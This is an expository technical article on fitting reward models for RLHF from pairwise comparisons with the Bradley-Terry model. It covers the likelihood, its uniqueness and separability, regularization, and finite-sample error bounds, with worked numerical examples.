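# Maximum likelihood estimation of reward models from pairwise comparisons in contextual bandits and Markov decision processes

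## Background on comparisons, rewards and labelers

Maximum likelihood estimation from pairwise comparisons turns choices into scores. People compare two items at a time and say which is better, and the method finds the scores that make their choices most probable. Statisticians have applied it to chess players, foods and sports teams. In machine learning, it is the usual way to build a *reward model*, a function that assigns each chatbot answer or stretch of robot behavior a number meant to reflect what people prefer. Developers then train another system to produce answers or behavior that the reward model scores highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and a person who makes the choices is called a *labeler*.

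### Why labelers compare

Instead of comparing answers, labelers could write the ideal answer themselves, but that is slow and expensive. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that a single correct answer is hard to name for qualities such as politeness or creativity. Providing examples is even harder in robotics, since a person can hardly demonstrate a movement for a robot with a different number of legs. Judging is easier, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the use of human judgments to the fact that people recognize acceptable behavior far better than they can describe it.

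That is a reason to prefer judgments over demonstrations. Judgments given as scores out of ten require a labeler to keep the same scale from one day to the next and share it with everyone else on the project. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially when judging simulated robots.

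They also compared the two kinds of feedback in an experiment where a program that knew the true reward replaced the human labeler. They fitted one reward model to the program's comparisons and another to its exact totals. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the true rewards varied so widely in size that predicting them directly was hard. On Atari games, neither kind of feedback was consistently better. Since no humans gave scores, the experiment is evidence about which data are easier to fit, and the claim about human consistency still rests on the researchers' experience with their labelers.

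### From choices to behavior

Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models. The prompt is a question about whether the model knows who the South African president is. One response is just the name Jacob Zuma. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. The labeler preferred the longer response. In decision theory, the prompt is called the *context* and each response is a possible *action*.

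*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its InstructGPT models from judgments of this kind. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36 comparisons. The team trained a reward model to assign a single number to a prompt and response, with higher numbers for responses labelers preferred. They then adjusted the language model with proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to increase this learned reward, using a penalty to keep it from drifting too far from the starting model. Labelers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

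In their best-known robot example, Christiano and colleagues trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do a backflip. Nobody had a formula for a good backflip, so a person watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip or marked the two as equal or impossible to compare. The reward model assigned a number to every moment, and a clip's score was the sum of these numbers. A reinforcement learning algorithm kept training the robot on the current reward model, and this training produced new clips to compare. After 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time, Hopper did one backflip after another and landed upright. Here the labeler judges a piece of a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions in one run.

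### Bandits, decision processes and linear rewards

The two examples correspond to two mathematical settings. A *contextual bandit* is a one-step decision problem. A context $x$ is drawn from a distribution $\rho$, the system takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $R(x,a)$, and the episode ends. Ouyang and colleagues describe their training environment this way, with one prompt, one response and one reward. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that assigns each context an action or a probability for each action. Its value is the average reward it earns over contexts drawn from $\rho$.

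A *Markov decision process* (MDP) runs for $H$ steps. At step $h$ the system is in a state $s_h$ and takes an action $a_h$. It collects a reward $R_h(s_h,a_h)$ and moves to a next state whose probability depends on $s_h$ and $a_h$. The value of a policy is the expected sum of rewards over all $H$ steps. An action with a poor immediate reward can still be the right one if it leads to states with high later rewards, and this is the main thing a bandit leaves out. With $H=1$ the MDP reduces to a contextual bandit, as Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) note in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*.

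Neither setting restricts the reward function, and with no restriction a comparison of two responses would carry no information about a third. Theorists therefore usually assume a *linear reward*,

$$R_\theta(x,a)=\theta^\top\phi(x,a).$$

The *feature vector* $\phi(x,a)$ is a list of $d$ numbers describing the context $x$ and action $a$ together, and $\theta$ is a list of $d$ unknown weights. Zhu and colleagues bound their lengths by $\|\phi(x,a)\|\le L$ and $\|\theta\|\le B$, so the rewards of any two actions differ by at most $2LB$.

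For a language model, $\phi$ is typically the network without its last layer, which converts the network's internal summary of the text into predictions of the next word. Liu and colleagues list the length of the resulting vector as 768 entries for the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 for the largest GPT-3. In the theory, $\phi$ is known and fixed, and only $\theta$ is estimated. In practice, developers train the entire reward model, including the features. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that InstructGPT's features can change during reward training and say they hold them fixed for simplicity. This is a considerable simplification, because theorems involving $d$ describe the fitting of a last layer and may not accurately describe a network whose features change during training.

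### The Bradley-Terry model

Labelers do not always pick the item with the higher reward, so the method needs a rule connecting rewards to the chance of each choice. The standard one is the *Bradley-Terry model*. Writing $a\succ a'$ when a labeler prefers $a$ to $a'$,

$$P(a\succ a'\mid x)=\frac{e^{R(x,a)}}{e^{R(x,a)}+e^{R(x,a')}}=\sigma\big(R(x,a)-R(x,a')\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

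Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. For trajectories, the formula uses the sum of rewards along each trajectory instead of a single reward.

| Reward gap $R(x,a)-R(x,a')$ | Chance that the labeler prefers $a$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 4 | 98% |

Each extra point of reward multiplies an item's odds of being chosen by $e$, about 2.7. Suppose $a$ leads $b$ by one point and $b$ leads $c$ by one point, so that labelers choose the better item 73% of the time in both pairs. The model then implies that they prefer $a$ to $c$ 88% of the time, even if nobody has compared those two. This makes sparse data usable, but it also means that no set of rewards can fit majorities that go in a circle ($a$ over $b$, $b$ over $c$, $c$ over $a$). Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry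 model*, collect about two dozen derivations of the formula, including one they credit to Good in 1955 that assumes only this multiplication of odds.

Another derivation starts inside the labeler's head. Suppose the labeler perceives each item's reward with some random error, $R(x,a)+\varepsilon$ and $R(x,a')+\varepsilon'$, and picks whichever looks larger. Let the errors be independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of a value below $z$ is $\exp(-e^{-z})$. Write $\Delta$ for the true gap $R(x,a)-R(x,a')$. If the error on $a$ happens to equal $z$, then $a$ wins whenever $\varepsilon'<z+\Delta$, which has probability $\exp(-e^{-z}e^{-\Delta})$. Averaging over $z$ with the Gumbel density $e^{-z}\exp(-e^{-z})$, and substituting $t=e^{-z}$, gives

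$$P(a\succ a'\mid x)=\int_0^\infty e^{-t(1+e^{-\Delta})}\,dt=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}=\sigma(\Delta).$$

This reading also gives the reward a unit. The difference between two standard Gumbel errors has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so a reward gap of 1 is a little over half a standard deviation of the noise. If a labeler's errors doubled in size and their tastes did not change, the fitted reward gaps would halve.

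One explanation for Gumbel errors, from work by Thompson and Singh in 1967 that Hamilton and colleagues retell, is that a sensation is the strongest of many small stimuli. The maximum of many independent draws often approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, much as their average often approximately follows a Gaussian one. Gaussian errors lead to a different formula, the Thurstone-Mosteller model, though in practice the fitted model is usually very similar to the logistic one. Yellott (1977) proved in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* that for choices between pairs, other error distributions give exactly the same probabilities, and that Gumbel errors become the only possibility once people also choose among three items. Pairwise data can therefore support the logistic curve but cannot establish that the errors behind it are Gumbel,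 however much is collected.

The formula may be inaccurate when the gap in reward is large. It implies that labelers then make almost no mistakes, but real people misread a clip or press the wrong key at some steady rate. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that 10% of responses are made at random, with an equal chance of either option, which caps the probability of any choice at 95%.

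### Why only differences count

Rewards enter the formula only through their difference. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to the South Africa prompt changes no choice probability. In general, $R(x,a)$ and $R(x,a)+c(x)$ give the same choice probabilities for any function $c$, so comparisons within contexts determine the reward only up to one constant per context. A trained reward model's raw scores for answers to different prompts are not comparable, because the comparisons do not determine the overall level of the scores for each prompt.

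This ambiguity is harmless in a contextual bandit. Policies do not affect which context arrives, so the constant adds the same amount to every policy's value and does not change how the policies rank. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model so that the labelers' demonstrations scored zero on average.

With a linear reward, the reward gap between two actions is $\theta^\top(\phi(x,a)-\phi(x,a'))$. The vector in brackets is the *feature difference*, and a comparison gives information about $\theta$ only through this vector. A feature that takes the same value for both actions, such as the length of the prompt, cancels, so no number of comparisons can determine its weight in $\theta$. Zhu and colleagues require the entries of $\theta$ to sum to zero, which removes one such undetermined direction.

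In an MDP, actions influence which states come next, so if comparisons leave a constant undetermined in each state's reward, the choice of constants could change which policy is best. Comparing trajectories reduces this ambiguity because labelers judge sums of rewards over many states. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the two clips also generally began in different states, which links the reward levels of those states. The comparisons still can't determine a constant added at every step, because it raises two clips of equal length by the same amount.

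### A short history

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that people compare noisy impressions. A year later the mathematician Ernst Zermelo wrote down what is now called the Bradley-Terry formula to rate chess players. Hamilton and colleagues describe a lull of about 25 years before Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered the formula in 1952. In 1959 Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom about choice among larger sets, and some authors call the model Bradley-Terry-Luce. Bradley's *Paired Comparisons* lists food technology, marketing research and sports competitions as the most notable applications.

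In the early 2010s, researchers were training simple agents from human preferences, often with features they had designed by hand. Christiano and colleagues replaced these features with neural networks in 2017 and showed that the amount of human time required remained practical. Others applied the method to language models, first for tasks such as summarizing text, and InstructGPT extended it in 2022 to the broad mix of requests that customers send. In 2026, Liu and colleagues still treat the separate reward model as the standard framework, alongside newer methods such as direct preference optimization, which fit a policy to the comparisons without an explicit reward model.

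RLHF was in use before its theory was developed. Most earlier mathematical work on comparisons either gave each item an unrelated score or studied *dueling bandits*, where the aim is to lose little reward while making the comparisons. In 2023 Zhu and colleagues studied the RLHF setting, with a fixed set of comparisons and a reward linear in features, and asked how good a policy trained on the estimated reward would be. They took their bound on the error in $\theta$ from the dueling-bandit literature, but their analysis of the resulting policy was new. It led to further *finite-sample* results, which hold for a given number of comparisons $n$ and not only in the limit.

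Those results show how many comparisons are enough to estimate the reward accurately and to learn a good policy. They assume that a single true $\theta$ underlies every choice, which raises the question of whose reward the method estimates when there are $N$ labelers. Ouyang and colleagues stated that InstructGPT reflects the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers.

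Their labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If all labelers shared one reward and every pair of responses had the same reward gap, noise alone would produce this rate at a gap of about 1.6, with each labeler picking the better response 84% of the time. But the rate would be the same if 84% of labelers always preferred one response and 16% always preferred the other.

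## The likelihood and its maximum in a contextual bandit

We assume for now that all labelers share one true reward, so it doesn't matter who judged which pair. The data are $n$ records, each containing a context $x_i$, two actions $a_i$ and $a_i'$, and a label $y_i$, which is 1 if the labeler preferred $a_i$ and 0 if they preferred $a_i'$. The feature difference is $z_i=\phi(x_i,a_i)-\phi(x_i,a_i')$. Under the Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward, the probability that $y_i=1$ is $\sigma(\theta^\top z_i)$.

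If the labels are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is a product of $n$ such terms, and the maximum likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$ is the $\theta$ that makes this product largest. It is easier to work with the logarithm. Flipping its sign and dividing by $n$ gives the negative log-likelihood, also called the log loss or cross-entropy:

$$\ell(\theta)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[y_i\log\sigma(\theta^\top z_i)+(1-y_i)\log\big(1-\sigma(\theta^\top z_i)\big)\Big].$$

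A label with a 95% probability under $\theta$ adds 0.05 to the sum, and a label with a 5% probability adds 3.0. When labelers are noisy, the expected loss can't reach zero. If they prefer A to B 70% of the time, the best prediction for that pair is 70%, which has an expected loss of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for predicting 50%. Zhu and colleagues show that the true reward always minimizes the expected loss, even when the reward is not linear.

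### Gradient and Hessian

The derivative of $\sigma$ is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, and the logarithms cancel most of it. What remains is

$$\nabla\ell(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\sigma(\theta^\top z_i)-y_i\big)z_i,\qquad \nabla^2\ell(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma(\theta^\top z_i)\big(1-\sigma(\theta^\top z_i)\big)z_iz_i^\top.$$

The gradient is the sum, over all comparisons, of the feature difference multiplied by the prediction error. This sum is zero at a minimum. When every item has its own score, this means that each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number of wins. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, credit this interpretation to Fienberg.

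The Hessian is the data covariance $\frac1n\sum_i z_iz_i^\top$ with a weight on each comparison. The weight is 0.25 when the two rewards are equal and 0.045 when they differ by 3, so for the same feature difference, a comparison gives more information about $\theta$ when the rewards are closer. The bounds $L$ and $B$ limit every reward gap to $2LB$, so every weight is at least $1/(2+e^{2LB}+e^{-2LB})$, a constant that reappears in the error rates.

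Both formulas are those of logistic regression, with feature differences as the predictors. For trajectories, the only change is that $z_i$ becomes a difference of summed features. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, trace this form of the model to Springall in 1973. They also explain that reward models need it because a response in RLHF typically appears in just one comparison. That leaves half as many comparisons as responses, far too few to score each response separately. A chatbot leaderboard, by contrast, can give each chatbot its own score because 130 chatbots share 1.7 million comparisons.

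The regression has no intercept. Swapping the two actions in a record turns $z_i$ into $-z_i$ and $y_i$ into $1-y_i$ and leaves the loss unchanged, as it should if the order of presentation doesn't matter. An intercept would give a fixed advantage to whichever action came first. Butler and Whelan describe models with an intercept for tasters who favor the first sample and for teams that play at home. If labelers tend to pick the response on the left, adding an intercept is a sensible way to measure that habit.

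### Uniqueness and the free constant

For any direction $v$, the curvature $v^\top\nabla^2\ell(\theta)\,v$ is a weighted average of the squares $(z_i^\top v)^2$, so it is never negative. The loss is therefore convex, and every local minimum is a global one. The curvature is zero only if $v$ is perpendicular to every feature difference in the data, and moving $\theta$ in such a direction does not change the predicted probabilities for the comparisons in the data. If no such direction exists, there is at most one minimum.

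When each of $d$ items has its own score, one such direction always exists, because the same number can be added to every score. The sum-to-zero constraint of Zhu and colleagues removes this direction, and fixing one item's score at zero works equally well. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) notes that any constraint $\alpha^\top\theta=0$ also works if the entries of $\alpha$ do not sum to zero. The choice of constraint affects the scores but not the differences between them. No such constraint is enough if the items fall into two groups with no comparisons between them. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that an item in one group then cannot be ranked against an item in the other, however much data is collected within each group.

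With general features, the sum-to-zero constraint can be an assumption about labelers rather than just a convention. Adding $c$ to every weight raises an action's reward by $c$ times the sum of its features. This shifts all rewards in a context equally only if every action's features have the same sum, which there is no reason to expect of a language model's internal features. When the sums differ, the constraint rules out some rewards that comparisons could distinguish. Restricting $\theta$ to linear combinations of the observed feature differences removes the undetermined directions without ruling out such rewards.

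### A worked example

Take one context and two actions, A and B, and suppose 7 of 10 labels favor A. Only the gap $s=R(A)-R(B)$ matters. The total loss is $-7\log\sigma(s)-3\log(1-\sigma(s))$ and its derivative is $10\sigma(s)-7$. This is zero when $\sigma(s)=0.7$, so

$$\hat s=\log\frac{0.7}{0.3}=\log\frac73\approx0.85.$$

The second derivative at this point is $10\times0.7\times0.3=2.1$. The standard error of a maximum likelihood estimate is approximately one divided by the square root of this curvature, here $1/\sqrt{2.1}\approx0.69$. A 95% interval for the gap runs from about $-0.5$ to 2.2, which corresponds to a preference for A between 38% and 90%, so ten labels can't establish that A is the better action. With 1,000 labels in the same proportion, the curvature is 210 and the standard error is 0.069, which narrows the range to between 67% and 73%.

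Now add a third action, C, and suppose labelers prefer B to C 60% of the time. That gap is $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$. Nobody has compared A with C, but the model adds the two gaps, or equivalently multiplies the odds:

$$\frac{P(A\succ C)}{P(C\succ A)}=\frac73\times\frac32=3.5,\qquad P(A\succ C)=\frac{3.5}{4.5}\approx78\%.$$

If the scores must sum to zero, they are 0.70 for A, $-0.15$ for B and $-0.55$ for C. The predicted gap between A and C combines the uncertainty in the gaps from A to B and from B to C. With 10 labels per pair, its standard error is 0.94, and the 95% range for $P(A\succ C)$ is 35% to 96%. With 1,000 labels per pair, the range is 74% to 81%.

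These ranges assume the model is right, which it can't be when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose labelers in the example also compare A with C, and 6 of 10 prefer C. A then has 11 wins in 20 comparisons, C has 10 and B has 9. Matching expected wins to actual wins gives scores of about 0.13 for A, 0 for C and $-0.13$ for B. The fitted model predicts that labelers prefer A to C and C to B, each 53% of the time, although 60% of the labels in each pair went the other way.

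### When the labels agree too well

If all 10 labels favor A over B, the likelihood is $\sigma(s)^{10}$, which equals 0.62 at a gap of $s = 3$, 0.94 at 5 and 0.9995 at 10. The likelihood keeps rising with the gap and has no maximum, so the estimated gap is infinite. Ten labels for A occur about 3% of the time even if the true probability of preferring A is only 70%. With a single label, the estimate is always infinite.

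An infinite reward estimate for one rarely compared action can lead to choosing the wrong action. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, consider three actions with true rewards 1, 0 and 0. Labelers compare the first with the second 1,000 times and the first with the third only once. If they prefer the third action in that one comparison, which happens with probability 0.27, its estimated reward is infinitely far above that of the best action, and the other 1,000 labels do not correct this.

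In 1957, Ford found the exact condition for finite estimates when each item has its own score. As Butler and Whelan explain it, the estimates are all finite unless the items can be split into two groups such that the first group won every comparison against the second. In the three-action example without the A–C comparisons, if B had won all its comparisons with C, the estimated gap between B and C would be infinite, while the gap between A and B would stay at 0.85.

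The condition for general features has the same form. With the sign of each $z_i$ chosen so that it points toward the preferred action, the data are *separable* if some direction $b$ satisfies $z_i^\top b\ge0$ for every comparison and $z_i^\top b>0$ for at least one. Moving $\theta$ along $b$ then keeps increasing the likelihood, however far $\theta$ moves. A linear program can check for such a direction before the model is fitted.

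Separation becomes more likely as the number of features $d$ grows. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, studied logistic regression with Gaussian predictors in the limit where $d$ and $n$ grow together. If the labels are coin flips, the data are almost certainly separable once $d$ exceeds $n/2$. If the labels depend on the features, separation occurs at a smaller $d$, because a direction that predicts the labels well is close to separating them. With the 12,288 features of the largest GPT-3, a finite estimate would need more than 24,576 comparisons. This number is only a rough guide, because real feature differences are not Gaussian.

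### Bounds and penalties

One remedy is to minimize the loss only over parameters with $\|\theta\|\le B$. A minimum then always exists. If the ordinary estimate satisfies the bound, the constrained estimate is the same. If the data are separable, the constrained estimate lies on the boundary, so its size depends on $B$ instead of on the labels. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how this can distort the reward. Every comparison has the feature difference $(1,0)$, all labels agree, and the true parameter is $B\,(1/2,\sqrt3/2)$. The constrained estimate is $(B,0)$, which doubles the weight of the first feature and gives no weight to the second, even though the second matters more.

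A bound also biases the estimates when the data are separable or not, so the problem is not limited to separable data. Wang, Shah and Ravi (2019), in *Stretching the Effectiveness of MLE from Accuracy to Bias for Pairwise Comparisons*, simulated 25 items with true scores spread evenly from $-1$ to 1 and five comparisons for each pair, and required every estimated score to lie in the same range. On average, the estimates were too low for the best items and too high for the worst. An item whose true score is 1 cannot receive an estimate above 1, so its average estimate is too low. Without a bound, the mean squared error would be infinite, because there is always some chance that one item wins every comparison. They proved that a slightly wider bound greatly reduces the bias without changing the rate of the squared error. So it is safer to set $B$ somewhat too large than exactly right.

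The other common remedy penalizes the length of $\theta$ by minimizing $n\ell(\theta)+\frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ for some $\mu>0$. The penalty adds $\mu$ to the curvature in every direction, which guarantees exactly one minimum. It also sets $\theta$ to zero in directions the comparisons never measured, so if each item has its own score, the scores sum to zero. However, it shrinks every estimate, including those that would be finite without it. The table applies both remedies to a single pair, with scores that sum to zero.

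| Labels favoring A | Estimated gap, no remedy | With $B=\sqrt2$ (gap at most 2) | With penalty, $\mu=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 700 of 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 10 of 10 | infinite | 2.00 | 2.13 |
| 1,000 of 1,000 | infinite | 2.00 | 5.83 |

Under the penalty, 1,000 unanimous labels produce a much larger gap than 10, while the bound gives the same gap in both cases. The bound is convenient in proofs because it limits how extreme choice probabilities can be, but the penalty is usually better for fitting real data. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) uses the penalty on sets of comparisons that contain no cycles and are always separable. Its results were stable for $\mu$ below 1 and got worse above 1.

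### Computing the estimate

Setting the gradient to zero rarely gives a formula for $\hat\theta$, so software approaches it in steps. Newton's method uses both derivatives:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\big(\nabla^2\ell(\theta)\big)^{-1}\nabla\ell(\theta).$$

In the 7-of-10 example, starting from a gap of 0, the total gradient is $-2$ and the curvature is 2.5, so the first Newton step goes to 0.8. The second goes to 0.847, which is correct to three decimals. Gradient descent doesn't use the Hessian and instead subtracts a fixed multiple of the gradient at each step. With a multiplier of 1 on the average loss, it needs nearly 30 steps to come within 0.001 of the answer. But each step takes much less computation than a Newton step, which requires solving a system of $d$ equations. With 12,288 features, the Hessian has 151 million entries, which is still manageable for a last layer. To satisfy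 the constraints, gradient descent can subtract the mean from $\theta$ after each step and then shorten $\theta$ to length $B$ if it is too long.

On separable data without a remedy, neither method converges. Butler and Whelan remark that an iterative fit usually reaches its step limit because some estimates are infinite. In the 10-of-10 example, the gap under gradient descent grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, reaching about 6.9 after 1,000 steps, so the reported gap depends on when the program stops.

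To fit a neural network, developers replace $\theta^\top\phi(x,a)$ in the loss with the network's output and minimize the loss by stochastic gradient descent. At each step, they compute the gradient on a small random batch of comparisons and adjust all the weights slightly. The loss is still convex in the predicted reward gaps but no longer in the weights, so training can stop at a point that is not the global minimum. Two runs can also end with different rewards that fit the comparisons equally well.

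A large network can also separate its training data by memorizing individual labels, so the runaway estimate is a practical concern. Ouyang and colleagues found that the reward model's loss on new comparisons can rise after one pass through the data. Zhu and colleagues (2024) attribute this to pairs that were compared too few times. Their remedy gradually replaces the labels with the model's own predictions, so pairs with very few labels have little influence.

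Even if the last layer's weights are bounded, the network can still widen reward gaps by lengthening its feature vectors. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that training on the plain loss makes the lengths of these vectors more spread out, which they identify as the main cause of poor performance on unfamiliar inputs. They added a penalty that pushes the rewards in each batch to sum to zero, which discourages extreme rewards and fixes the free constant. This raised accuracy on complex comparisons in the RM-Bench test by more than 5% over the plain loss.

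The error guarantees are also weaker for nonlinear rewards. Zhu and colleagues extended their 2023 bound on the error in $\theta$ to this case, but the extended bound contains a term that does not shrink as $n$ grows. Sun and colleagues later proved a bound that shrinks to zero for a network that takes fixed features as input. It bounds the error in the predicted choice probabilities, not in the weights, and it assumes that training comes close to the lowest achievable loss, which stochastic gradient descent does not guarantee for a network.

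## How quickly the estimate approaches the true reward

For a linear reward with fixed features, Zhu and colleagues proved in 2023 how fast the error shrinks as comparisons accumulate. Write $\theta^*$ for the true parameter, $\hat\theta$ for the maximum likelihood estimate under the limit $\|\theta\|\le B$, and $\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_i z_iz_i^\top$ for the data covariance. For any $\lambda>0$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

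$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}.$$

The notation $\|v\|_M$ means $\sqrt{v^\top Mv}$, a length that weights some directions more than others. $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the reward gaps that $L$ and $B$ allow. $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the bound fails, and $\lambda$ appears only in the analysis, not in the fitting. The constant $C$ doesn't depend on the problem, but Zhu and colleagues don't give its value, so a developer can use the bound to see how fast the error shrinks with more labels but not to calculate how many labels to buy.

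If the $\lambda$ term is negligible, halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, and keeping the same error with twice as many features takes about twice as many. Extra confidence takes relatively few more comparisons. Lowering $\delta$ from 5% to 0.1% raises $\log(1/\delta)$ from 3.0 to 6.9, which requires about as many extra comparisons as adding four features.

### What the norm leaves out

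Without the $\lambda$ term, the squared norm is

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_\Sigma^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big((\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top z_i\big)^2.$$

Each term is the squared error in the estimated reward gap of one compared pair, so the norm is the root-mean-square error over the pairs in the data. Suppose 990 of 1,000 comparisons have the feature difference $(1,0)$ and 10 have $(0,1)$. If the norm is 0.1, the first weight can be off by about 0.1, but the second can be off by 1. Without the last ten comparisons, the norm could be zero even if the second weight were off by any amount.

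Adding $\lambda I$ gives every direction some weight, but it adds no information about directions that no comparison has measured. In such a direction, the left side of the bound is $\sqrt\lambda$ times the error, and the right side is at least $C\sqrt\lambda B$. The bound therefore can't guarantee an error below $CB$, which adds little to what the limit on $\theta$ already guarantees. Zhu and colleagues suggest $\lambda=(d+\log(1/\delta))/(B^2\gamma^2n)$, which makes the two terms under the root equal. If the comparisons measure every direction in which $\theta$ can vary, $\lambda$ can be zero.

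For a new pair with feature difference $z$, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality turns the bound into a statement about the estimated reward gap:

$$|z^\top(\hat\theta-\theta^*)|\le\|z\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}\,\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}.$$

The first factor is large when the data contain few comparisons in the direction of $z$. It appears again when a policy based on the estimate favors actions that labelers rarely compared.

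### Why the bound holds

The proof compares how steeply the loss rises away from $\theta^*$ with how much label noise can tilt the loss. The error is $u=\hat\theta-\theta^*$.

Start with the curvature. Every comparison has a weight of at least $\gamma$ in the Hessian, so $v^\top\nabla^2\ell(\theta)v\ge\gamma\|v\|_\Sigma^2$ for every $v$. Between $\theta^*$ and $\hat\theta$, the loss therefore curves upward at least as much as a parabola with this curvature:

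$$\ell(\hat\theta)\ge\ell(\theta^*)+\nabla\ell(\theta^*)^\top u+\frac\gamma2\|u\|_\Sigma^2.$$

Because $\hat\theta$ minimizes the loss over a set that contains $\theta^*$, we also have $\ell(\hat\theta)\le\ell(\theta^*)$. Together with the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this gives

$$\frac\gamma2\|u\|_\Sigma^2\le-\nabla\ell(\theta^*)^\top u\le g\,\|u\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I},\qquad g=\|\nabla\ell(\theta^*)\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}.$$

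The next step is to show that $g$ is small. The gradient at the truth is the average of $(\sigma(\theta^{*\top}z_i)-y_i)z_i$. Each prediction error in brackets has mean zero and a variance of at most $1/4$. The labels are independent, so the cross terms vanish on average:

$$\mathbb E[g^2]\le\frac1{4n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n z_i^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}z_i=\frac1{4n}\operatorname{tr}\big((\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\Sigma\big)\le\frac d{4n}.$$

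Each of the $d$ directions contributes at most 1 to the trace, so the trace is at most $d$, which is how the number of features enters the bound. A tail inequality that Hsu, Kakade and Zhang published in 2012 converts the average into a bound that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, namely $g^2\le C_1(d+\log(1/\delta))/n$ for some constant $C_1$.

It remains to combine the two. Both parameters have length at most $B$, so $\|u\|\le2B$, and replacing $\Sigma$ by $\Sigma+\lambda I$ adds at most $4\lambda B^2$ to the squared norm. Writing $e=\|u\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}$,

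$$e^2\le\frac{2g}{\gamma}e+4\lambda B^2,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad e\le\frac{2g}{\gamma}+2B\sqrt\lambda.$$

Inserting the guarantee for $g$ gives the bound, up to the constant. The argument applies when the pairs are fixed before any labels are collected, so it doesn't directly cover a program that chooses each pair based on earlier labels.

### A sharper approximation for large samples

When $n$ is large, the error is approximately Gaussian. If $\theta^*$ lies strictly within the limit and the comparisons measure every free direction, the error has mean zero and covariance $H^{-1}/n$, where $H=\nabla^2\ell(\theta^*)$. Since $H$ is at least $\gamma\Sigma$ in every direction, the average squared error in the norm of $\Sigma$ is

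$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma H^{-1})}n\le\frac d{\gamma n}.$$

The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy thus grows at most as $1/\gamma$, whereas the finite-sample bound has $1/\gamma^2$. That bound is looser because its proof assumes the noise of a fair coin flip and the curvature of the most lopsided pair for every label. No comparison has both, because a label's variance and its weight in the Hessian both equal $\sigma(1-\sigma)$. A lopsided pair therefore contributes little curvature but also little noise.

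*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) uses a finite-sample version of this result that Jun and other coauthors proved in 2021. For one feature difference $z$, the error in the estimated gap is, with high probability, at most $2.4\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z/n}$ times the square root of a logarithmic term. The theorem requires enough data that no single comparison has much influence, which works out to an $n$ of at least about $460d^2$. With 10 features, 100 distinct feature differences and $\delta=5\%$, the condition requires more than 65,000 comparisons. With the 12,288 features of the largest GPT-3, it requires at least about 70 billion. The bound of Zhu and colleagues is looser but holds for every $n$.

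### The cost of large reward gaps

The slope of the logistic function is smallest at the largest gap, $2LB$:

$$\gamma=\frac1{2+e^{2LB}+e^{-2LB}}.$$

For reward gaps above about 3, increasing the gap by 1 multiplies $1/\gamma$ by nearly $e$. The last column of the table uses the Gaussian approximation for a single pair whose true gap equals the largest gap.

| Largest reward gap | Chance of choosing the better item | $1/\gamma$ | $1/\gamma^2$ | Labels for a standard error of 0.1 |
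|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 26 | 510 |
| 2 | 88% | 9.5 | 91 | 950 |
| 3 | 95% | 22 | 490 | 2,200 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 23,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 490 million | 2.2 million |

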